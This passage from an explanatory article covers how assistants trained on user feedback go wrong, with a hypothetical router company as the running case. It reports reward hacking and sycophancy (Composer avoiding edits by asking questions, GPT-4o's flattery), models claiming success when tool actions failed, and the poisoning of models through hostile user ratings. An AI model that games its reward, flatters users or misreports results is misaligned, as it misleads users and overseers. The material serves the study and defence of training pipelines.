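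The other fault was less obvious. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made, so a risky edit could lower its score but a clarifying question couldn't. Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Penalising every question would have been wrong, because some requests are ambiguous. But the reward kept favouring questions however often Composer asked them, and without a fix the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, though Jackson and colleagues don't say exactly how.

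The router company's handover reward (0.3 for a solved problem, −0.7 for a failed attempt and 0 for a handover) has a similar weakness. An assistant that solves 60% of every kind of request would earn an average of −0.1 per attempt, so training would teach it to hand everyone over. It would then have no attempts to learn from. The company should track the handover rate and make the assistant attempt a random sample of low-risk requests.

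It should also count the records that its pipeline drops, separately for each checkpoint and for easy and hard requests. If a timeout or an unreadable reply removes a bad result from the data, training can make such failures more common.

### Whether real users expose the fault

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to finish their work and won't tolerate cheating, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. This argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, which is uncertain.

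The GPT-4o update supports only part of this claim. Users did expose the flattery publicly within days, but their complaints came from outside OpenAI's measurements. Users in the trial had reacted well, and OpenAI took their reactions as a reason to release the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even an unusual complaint could attract attention, whereas the router company might get only a few emails from confused customers.

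Users also disagreed about whether flattery was a fault. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyses users' posts about ChatGPT, describes people who no longer knew which of its answers to believe. Others found ChatGPT's validation helpful, and some treated it as a form of therapy. A company that averages these users' ratings could easily conclude that nothing is wrong.

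Cursor's argument is much stronger for coding than for personal advice, because programmers usually find out fairly soon whether code works, and broken code wastes their time. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant may not find out for a year whether it is. Even for coding, Cursor relied on monitoring to catch the drop in edits.

### Optimising a reward model too far

A model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes even when raters judge every reply correctly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using OpenAI's models. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of replies.

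When they trained a policy against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. They fitted the gold score, $R$, with two formulas, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The first is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ replies and the reward model picks one. The second is for reinforcement learning. In both, $a$ controls the early gain and $b$ the later loss. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, best-of-$n$ reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at $d = 2.5$. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25, or choosing among about 1,400 replies. At $d = 5$, the gain has fallen to zero.

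Random errors explain part of this, because the highest scores tend to be overestimates, as they were in the early dialogue models. If true quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of any rise in the score is real. But random errors alone would only shrink the gain, not turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

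Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty acted like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

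Collecting fresh labels and refitting the reward model should postpone the fall. If training covers the same total distance in $k$ rounds, and $a$ and $b$ stay constant, each round adds $(d/k)(a - b\log(d/k))$. The total is

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

so repetition adds $b\,d\log k$. Four rounds add twice as much as two, since $\log 4 = 2\log 2$, but eight add only three times as much.

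Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, a gold model labelled the answers, and the team fitted a new reward model and trained a new policy. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most methods improved little after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained.

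Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting each policy from the model trained only by imitation also worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. These results support the design of Bai and colleagues' weekly loop, which had used both practices.

Wolf and colleagues used a policy with only 410 million parameters. A more important limitation for a service that learns from its users is that their simulated labeller was right by definition. Fresh labels brought the reward model closer to the labeller in every round. If the labeller had preferred flattery, the same process would have made the reward model match that preference more closely.

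More comparisons also allow more optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that training may use. Comparisons can only identify good replies among those that people compared, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 11.5. That justifies about 25% more divergence and brings about 12% more gain. Any divergence beyond the smaller limit risks exploiting errors.

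In their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this form fitted the peak gold score far better than growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the tests selected or reweighted existing replies without training a policy. Aouad and colleagues suggest testing human preferences and policy training next.

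The router company can't get a KL limit from the formula alone, because the constants depend on the task. It can find the limit by saving checkpoints at increasing KL divergence and having raters compare them. It should stop at the checkpoint raters prefer most, even if the reward model's score is still rising.

| Symptom | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings improve but problems come back | Compare each checkpoint's ratings with second tickets a week later | Reward the later outcome, and set a minimum quality that approval can't offset |
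| The model agrees with users more often than before | Ask the same question with a correct and an incorrect opinion attached | Reduce the weight on approval, limit the rise in agreement, and let expert testers block a release |
| A phrase or habit spreads, such as early goodbyes | Compare its frequency across checkpoints and the reward for replies with and without it | Correct what the reward model credits, since a word filter may leave the cause in place |
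| The model claims success when an action failed | Match its claims against tool records | Take that part of the reward from the tool's result |
| Average results look good but a few users come to harm | Read highly rated conversations with users who seem dependent or easily led | Stop rewarding approval in those conversations, and check for subtler versions of the same behaviour |
| Broken calls, questions or handovers replace attempts | Count non-attempts and dropped records by checkpoint and difficulty | Give every outcome a suitable reward, including invalid ones |
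| The reward model's score rises but raters see no improvement | Have raters compare checkpoints at increasing KL divergence | Stop at the peak, label current replies, pool them with the old labels and restart from the imitation model |

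## How repeated training narrows, degrades or exposes the model

Repeated rounds of training can harm a model even if every label is correct. The labels come only from customers who still use the assistant, and they cover only the replies it still gives. Each update can also make the model worse at something it used to do well. And anyone with an account has some influence over the replies the next model gives other users.

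### A log that confirms itself

A model mostly gives the replies that earlier training made likely, so the next log mostly contains reactions to those. If a good reply happened to get worse reactions than it deserved in the first log, training makes that reply rarer, and the evidence that could correct the mistake stops arriving. Customers who needed the rarer reply may give up on the assistant, and then later logs no longer show that it fails them.

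Suppose 1,000 of the router company's customers have a slow connection every month. Wi-Fi causes 600 of the cases and the line causes 400, but the customers' messages look the same. A restart fixes 80% of the Wi-Fi faults and 20% of the line faults, which is 56% of all cases. A cable test and the advice based on it fix 60% of the Wi-Fi faults and 75% of the line faults, which is 66% of all cases. But the old log contains only 20 cable tests, of which 11 worked. That is 55%, and a result that low would occur by chance about one time in five. Because 55% is below the restart's 56%, the new model tells everyone to restart. Each month, half of the customers whose connection it doesn't fix stop using it.

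| Month | Customers still asking | Share with line faults | Problems solved | Success rate in the log | Success rate on a fixed test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40% | 560 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 780 | 31% | 480 | 62% | 56% |
| 3 | 630 | 23% | 418 | 66% | 56% |

The success rate in the log rises by ten points although the model's advice hasn't changed, and the number of problems solved falls by a quarter. The fixed test set is a sample of first-month requests for which engineers later established the fault. The model's score on it stays at 56% because the sample doesn't change when users leave. The unchanged score shows that the improvement in the log is false, but it doesn't identify the cable test as the cause.

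Randomising some replies would give the company some evidence that the cable test works better. If a random tenth of customers get the cable test in the first month, about 66 of those 100 succeed, compared with 56% of the rest. That gap is just large enough to justify a bigger trial. The company has to start early, because by the third month many of the people who needed the cable test have left. Among the customers who remain, the cable test works for 63% and a restart for 66%. The company should also count as failures any customers who leave and then phone support, instead of dropping them from the figures.

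### Skills that disappear

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. For example, a month of training on reset procedures might make the assistant worse at answering in Spanish. Researchers disagree about whether on-policy training forgets less than imitation.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and tested them on others, including mathematics and safety. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers improved the new task with no noticeable loss elsewhere, while imitating a larger model's answers caused severe forgetting. The KL penalty wasn't the main reason reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, since removing it usually made little difference. Imitating answers that the starting model had written still caused forgetting,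 but having the model being trained write new answers before each pass through the data reduced it substantially. Limiting forgetting may therefore not require answers from the very latest version of the model.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that they could predict forgetting from how far the trained model $\pi$ had moved from the starting model $\pi_0$ on the new task's prompts:

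$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

In a toy version, a small network was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, odd or even. Because many answers were equally correct, reinforcement learning could settle on ones close to what the network already did, while imitation trained it on whichever correct answers the researchers supplied. How far training moved a model from its original behaviour explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy version and 71% in language models. When the researchers supplied the correct answers closest to the network's original behaviour, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

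A company can measure this distance without knowing which old skills are at risk, but it doesn't fully predict forgetting, according to *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026). The source of the imitated answers also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model trained to imitate a large Qwen model forgot much more broadly than a smaller Qwen model trained the same way. Training on logs from a retired assistant of another model family could cause the same broad forgetting.

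Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from poorly chosen training settings. On a tool-use task, smaller updates and smaller batches cost imitation one point on the new task but saved nine points on older abilities. They then chose settings for both goals at once and compared imitation with an on-policy form of self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that can see a worked answer. The figures are percentage points:

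| New task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: loss elsewhere | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Imitation kept up with self-distillation on two tasks but fell behind on the third, and self-distillation worked across a wider range of settings. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Chen and colleagues had also tried smaller updates and found that imitation then fell short on the new task, while Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and still saw more forgetting from imitation. On-policy training looks like the safer choice for a team that can't test many settings. All three studies used tasks with checkable answers and trained on at most three tasks in a row, which is very different from training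 on fifty weekly rounds of customer feedback.

Joshi and colleagues also found a way to check for forgetting with fewer tests. Three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as their full set of nine. Most of the damage appeared when the model had to write something, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable, so a company that checks only those scores would probably miss it.

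Replay, which mixes old tasks into new training, is a simple precaution against forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replays the model's own answers to earlier tasks. In the hardest test, this reduced the average drop in scores on earlier tasks from 13.9 points to 2.3 with a replay budget of 1%, and to 0.7 with 10%. Replaying low-scoring answers worked less well than ordinary replay, so the company still has to select good answers.

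### Replies that become more alike

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF and DPO exaggerate the preferences of the majority. If a share $p$ of people prefer reply A to reply B, the Bradley-Terry model puts their rewards $\log(p/(1-p))$ apart, and training changes the odds to

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

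Suppose 60% of customers prefer numbered steps, 40% prefer a paragraph, and the starting model uses each format half the time. If β is 0.1, which is at the top of the usual range, the trained model uses numbered steps 98% of the time.

Many rounds of training with a strong penalty can change the model as much as one round with a weak penalty. With a β of 1, the model gives numbered steps 60% of the time after the first round. If each later round uses the latest model as its reference, the share rises to 69% after the second round, 77% after the third and 98% after the tenth. If preferences don't change, $k$ such rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty of $\beta/k$. Keeping the original reference model and restarting each round from it avoids this build-up.

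Average ratings won't reveal the narrowing because each reply can still be good, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out. Raising the sampling temperature won't restore variety that training has removed, according to research cited in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). A stronger KL penalty and early stopping are common remedies, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the problem can persist despite careful tuning.

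Repeated training doesn't always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' replies start out too varied for the task, and that imitation can increase or reduce variety as needed. The router company can check its own model by sampling 20 replies to each of 100 fixed requests and counting the different solutions.

### Improvement and decay in a simulated loop

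In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran a nightly training loop long enough to see improvement turn into decline. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a simulated shopper reacted to each attempt. Each night, Kongsilp fine-tuned an adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted and on recent lessons. The judge varied between experiments. The model initially scored about 13 out of 100 on a fixed set of test tasks.

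| What chose the lessons | Score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 | n/a |
| The model's own judgement | 27 | n/a |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23 | 5 after a year (separate runs) |
| A separate model that read the user's reaction | 45 | 15 after 60 days |
| No training | 14 | n/a |

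When the model judged its own attempts without seeing the user's words, its score rose to 55 by day 7 and then fell. When it saw the user's words, its score followed the same path under four adapter designs, including two that froze what the model had learned on earlier nights. But the model also got retries under every judge except the true outcome, and successful retries became preference pairs, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap.

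The separate reader in the table was the third version and was used with shoppers who reacted more like real people. The second version scored politeness as approval, and gave the top score to an attempt in which the shopper thanked the assistant for trying and left without buying anything. Three of the second version's five runs collapsed after one night of training on one to three such attempts.

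The third version first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, a tenth as many as with the true outcome. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and suggests investigating it by limiting training on the true outcome to two attempts a day.

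Across 97 two-week runs, a higher share of failed attempts among the lessons correlated with a lower final score (rank correlation −0.81). The correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces almost nothing but failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence, since all runs started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven finished with a score of 3 or below. Only one of the other thirteen, a run that never learned from anything, finished below 28.

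Kongsilp also tried τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the simulated customer can't see whether the agent changed the database correctly. Customers thanked the agent even after failures, so 80% of the accepted lessons came from failed tasks. A model with 1.7 billion parameters went from completing 23% of test tasks to 4% in 30 days. The same model still fell to 13% when lessons were accepted based on the true outcome. About three quarters of those lessons concerned airlines, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecoms, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Each condition had only three runs, and the tests were small.

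These results shouldn't be used to predict how fast a large assistant would decay. In WebShop, the model mostly learned to complete a purchase, and the products it bought hardly improved. But the difference between what users can and can't see applies directly to such an assistant. The router company's customers can tell whether their connection works but not whether the assistant booked a refund correctly, which is another reason to take the refund part of the reward from the company's own records.

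### Hostile and careless feedback

Careless ratings are mostly noise. If 1,000 customers rate up or down at random, their ratings nearly cancel, typically leaving a surplus of about 30 one way or the other. A hundred ratings that all favour the same false claim leave a surplus of 100 in its favour.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that ratings from a single ordinary user can change a model's responses to other users. In experiments on small open models, such ratings made the models more likely to treat invented facts and false financial news as true, and to write insecure code. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the data, so a large service can't rely on honest users' ratings to offset them. Scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed.

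The effect was much weaker when the models answered open questions about invented facts instead of choosing between two statements. Commercial services may also have safeguards that the team couldn't examine. Hillel and colleagues didn't test any defences, so the case for the ones below is based on reasoning alone.

A cap on each customer's ratings should be a fixed number, such as five a month, because a percentage would let more bad ratings through as the service grows. The company could also require support from 20 unrelated customers before a new claim reaches training. Fake accounts get around both rules. Requiring a router's serial number makes fake accounts more expensive, but it excludes people who ask questions before buying. The 20-customer rule would also exclude a real fault reported by only three owners of an old router, so staff should check rare reports by hand.

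Provenance records link each rating to an account, a date, the model that wrote the reply and every checkpoint trained on that rating. After an attack, which the records don't prevent, the company can use them to find everything else the hostile account rated and the last checkpoint made before that account started rating. Without them, the company might have to throw away months of good feedback.

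Anomaly checks look for sudden bursts of ratings, near-identical conversations and customers who consistently disagree with everyone else. They may never flag an attacker who rates slowly, and most of the people they do flag will be innocent. If 10 of 5,000 customers are hostile, a check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 9 hostile customers and about 50 honest ones. A regional outage can also cause false flags by producing hundreds of similar complaints within an hour. Flagged ratings should therefore be held for review, not deleted.

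Held-out tests have to cover the facts and habits an attacker might want to change, since general benchmark scores can look normal even after a successful attack. The company can ask the old and new checkpoints several thousand product and security questions and list every factual difference between their answers. Each difference should trace back to a changed manual or policy. This won't catch a false claim on a subject the questions don't cover. The company can also check highly rated replies against its manuals before training and leave out claims it can't confirm.

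### Private text in the weights

A privacy filter will miss some personal details, and a model can memorise these and later reproduce them. The risk is highest for unusual strings and for text repeated many times in training. If a conversation stays in the training data for a year of weekly rounds, with two passes per round, a model that continues from the previous week's weights trains on it 104 times. If each week's model instead starts from the same original weights, it trains on the conversation only twice.

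The company can test for memorisation by planting invented account numbers in the training data. If the trained model gives them a higher probability than similar numbers left out of the data, real details are probably at risk too. A model that passes the test may still have memorised real details, because some real conversations may be easier to memorise than the planted numbers.

Deleting a conversation from a trained model is hard because no separate part of the weights stores it. Each update changes the weights that the next update starts from, so subtracting one update later wouldn't recreate the model that would have existed without it. The company can train the model not to repeat a passage, but a different prompt may still elicit it. An output filter can block the exact words but may miss a paraphrase.

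If every round of training restarts from the starting model, the company can leave the conversation out as part of routine retraining. The conversation then has no influence on the next checkpoint, provided that the starting model wasn't trained on it and the company also retrains the reward model without it. Older checkpoints kept for rollback still contain what they learned from it, so they need an expiry date.

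### Keeping the lessons outside the weights

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and stores lessons in a searchable memory called Spark. After each conversation, the agent learns whether it succeeded and writes a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that". It searches for relevant rules before acting in later conversations. In one version, the agent also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Without that correction, it is allowed to record what to avoid but not to guess the right action.

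The test used 97 simulated banking requests. Every version of the agent could search about 700 policy documents. The agent attempted each request four times, and the simulated customer's wording varied. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. In the last column, the agent could only read the lessons that the other model had written from corrections.

| Model | No lessons | Success or failure only | With corrections | Other model's lessons |
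|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | n/a | 39.7% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 22 of the 84 requests that it never solved without lessons. But the corrections came close to giving it the answers, because each covered the same request that it later retried. On first attempts, the agent did about as well as it did without lessons, even though the memory already held rules from other requests. The experiment therefore supports using a memory for recurring problems, but it didn't test unfamiliar kinds of request.

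Mistral Large didn't always retain a lesson, either. After a success, it succeeded on the next attempt 65% of the time with corrections and 88% with verdicts alone. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once, used feedback that contained no errors, and work for the company that makes Spark.

Staff can correct or delete a stored lesson without retraining the model, but stored lessons don't improve the model's underlying skill. A lesson helps only if the agent finds it, identifies it as relevant and can follow it. A bad lesson can also reach the next customer immediately, without a release test. Spark merges similar lessons and derives new ones from groups of old ones, so traces of a deleted lesson could survive in others.

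The adapters that Li and colleagues train fall between a memory and permanent changes to the model's weights. Removing an adapter restores the original model but discards everything the adapter learned. The router company could store known fixes and facts that change in a memory, and train the weights only on habits supported by interactions with many unrelated customers.

### Monitoring and rollback

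Even after the company restores old weights, the next round can still train on what the withdrawn checkpoint wrote. The company should exclude those replies and the reactions to them until someone has checked them. It should also restore the reward model, hidden instructions and memory used with the old checkpoint, without undoing corrections to facts or deletions of personal data. The thresholds in the table are starting points that the company should adjust to its own traffic.

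| Failure | What to monitor | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The log confirms itself | A fixed test set, randomised replies, and customers who leave or phone | Don't release on the log's success rate alone. Pause if it rises while more customers leave. |
| Earlier skills disappear | Written answers to old tasks, by language and type of request | Roll back if any group loses more than two points and chance is an unlikely explanation |
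| Replies become too alike | Different solutions among 20 replies to each fixed request | Restart from the original reference model if variety falls by a fifth without better outcomes |
| Failures become lessons | A random sample of accepted lessons, checked against real outcomes | Stop training if more than 10% are failures, and restore the last checkpoint from before they entered |
| Lessons are scarce or lopsided | The number of lessons for each type of request | Skip the update, or add verified examples and replay for the neglected types |
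| Hostile ratings change an answer | Factual changes with no matching change in a manual or policy | Return to the last checkpoint before the first suspect rating, remove those ratings and retrain |
| The model memorises private text | Planted account numbers and customers' reports | Withdraw the checkpoint, and retrain without the text from a model that never saw it |
| A stored lesson is wrong | Outcomes of conversations that used each lesson | Disable the lesson and everything derived from it, then check the customers it affected |
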